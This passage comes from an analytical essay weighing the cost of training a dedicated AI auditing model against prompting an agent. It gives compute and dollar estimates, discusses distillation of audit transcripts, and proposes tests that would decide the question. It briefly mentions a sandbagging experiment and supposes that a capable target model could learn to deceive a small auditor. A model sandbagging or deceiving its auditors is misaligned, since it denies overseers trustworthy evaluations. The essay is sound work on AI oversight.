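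This extends the backwards reasoning of Li and colleagues' investigators from prompts to almost any experiment. Transluce argues that the training data can't be wrong because the results come from running the program. The data does accurately show what the program output, but when an output records a judge's opinion, that opinion can be mistaken.

The plan calls for about 100,000 programs with 10,000 inputs each, or a billion runs and a trillion tokens. Training a model with $P$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6PD$ operations, so for 30 billion parameters the total is

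$$6 \times (3 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{12} = 1.8 \times 10^{23}$$

At an assumed $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second per GPU, this takes 125,000 GPU-hours, or $300,000 at $2.40 an hour. The experiments could easily cost more. Even at a tenth of a cent per run, they would add $1 million, and each run of the sandbagging program needs 40 answers from the target.

At a saving of $5 per finding, it would take 260,000 findings to recover a fixed cost of $1.3 million. Nobody is likely to collect that many, so training the model makes financial sense only if many organisations share it or if it finds things that other auditors can't. The model would also have to stay useful as targets change, but its training corpus describes experiments on one particular target, and a new target might need a new corpus.

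The finished auditor would look a lot like a prompted agent. In an imagined example, it has to make a target switch languages without being asked. Its first attempt fails because it requests an answer in two languages. It then tries questions about foreign sayings, reads the scores and broadens the approach that worked. A cheap judge scores up to eight trial attempts, and a more expensive one scores the final answer. Whatever the auditor learned in training, each audit would also incur the cost of reasoning and repeated attempts.

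Distillation is a less ambitious way to combine the two approaches. A developer runs a strong prompted agent many times and trains a small model to imitate its best conversations. Huang and colleagues used seven thousand conversations for each behaviour. Running that many Petri audits would cost about $5,700, at 81 cents each. That is more than twice the cost of the training run in the main example, but an organisation that audits regularly already has the transcripts. The small model would be cheaper to run and might learn the agent's tactics, although it would probably struggle when a target responded in a way the transcripts didn't cover. The developer would also have to distil it again as the strong agent improved.

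Some organisations might train an auditor even if it never saved money. Steinhardt wants groups outside the leading companies to be able to audit frontier models without having to build a frontier model themselves, because a company that audits its own products has a conflict of interest. He also thinks smaller auditors are less likely to have strange tendencies. This seems reasonable, but a sufficiently capable target could learn to deceive a small auditor, especially if the developer used that auditor while training the target.

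### What would change the answer

The best evidence for prompting would be that a current small model finds as many distinct faults with good instructions as it does after training. Training would then be unnecessary even for cheap sweeps. Prompting would also gain support if a team replaced only the model in its prompted agent and the yield clearly rose, especially if it doubled at the same price. If seeds written by Bloom found as much as seeds written by people, the prompted agent would also lose one of its largest remaining labour costs.

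The case for training would be stronger if the same training kept improving each new small model by a similar amount. It would also be stronger if an investigator trained on one frontier model kept at least half its yield on the next.

Transluce has also set itself a useful test. After reinforcement learning, its model should at least come close to evolutionary search at eliciting behaviours like those in *WeirdChat*, when both use the same computation per question. If it falls well short, the search would be the better choice, since it needs no training. If it outperforms the search, and does so again on a target that wasn't in its training data, a large trained auditor might be worth its fixed cost.
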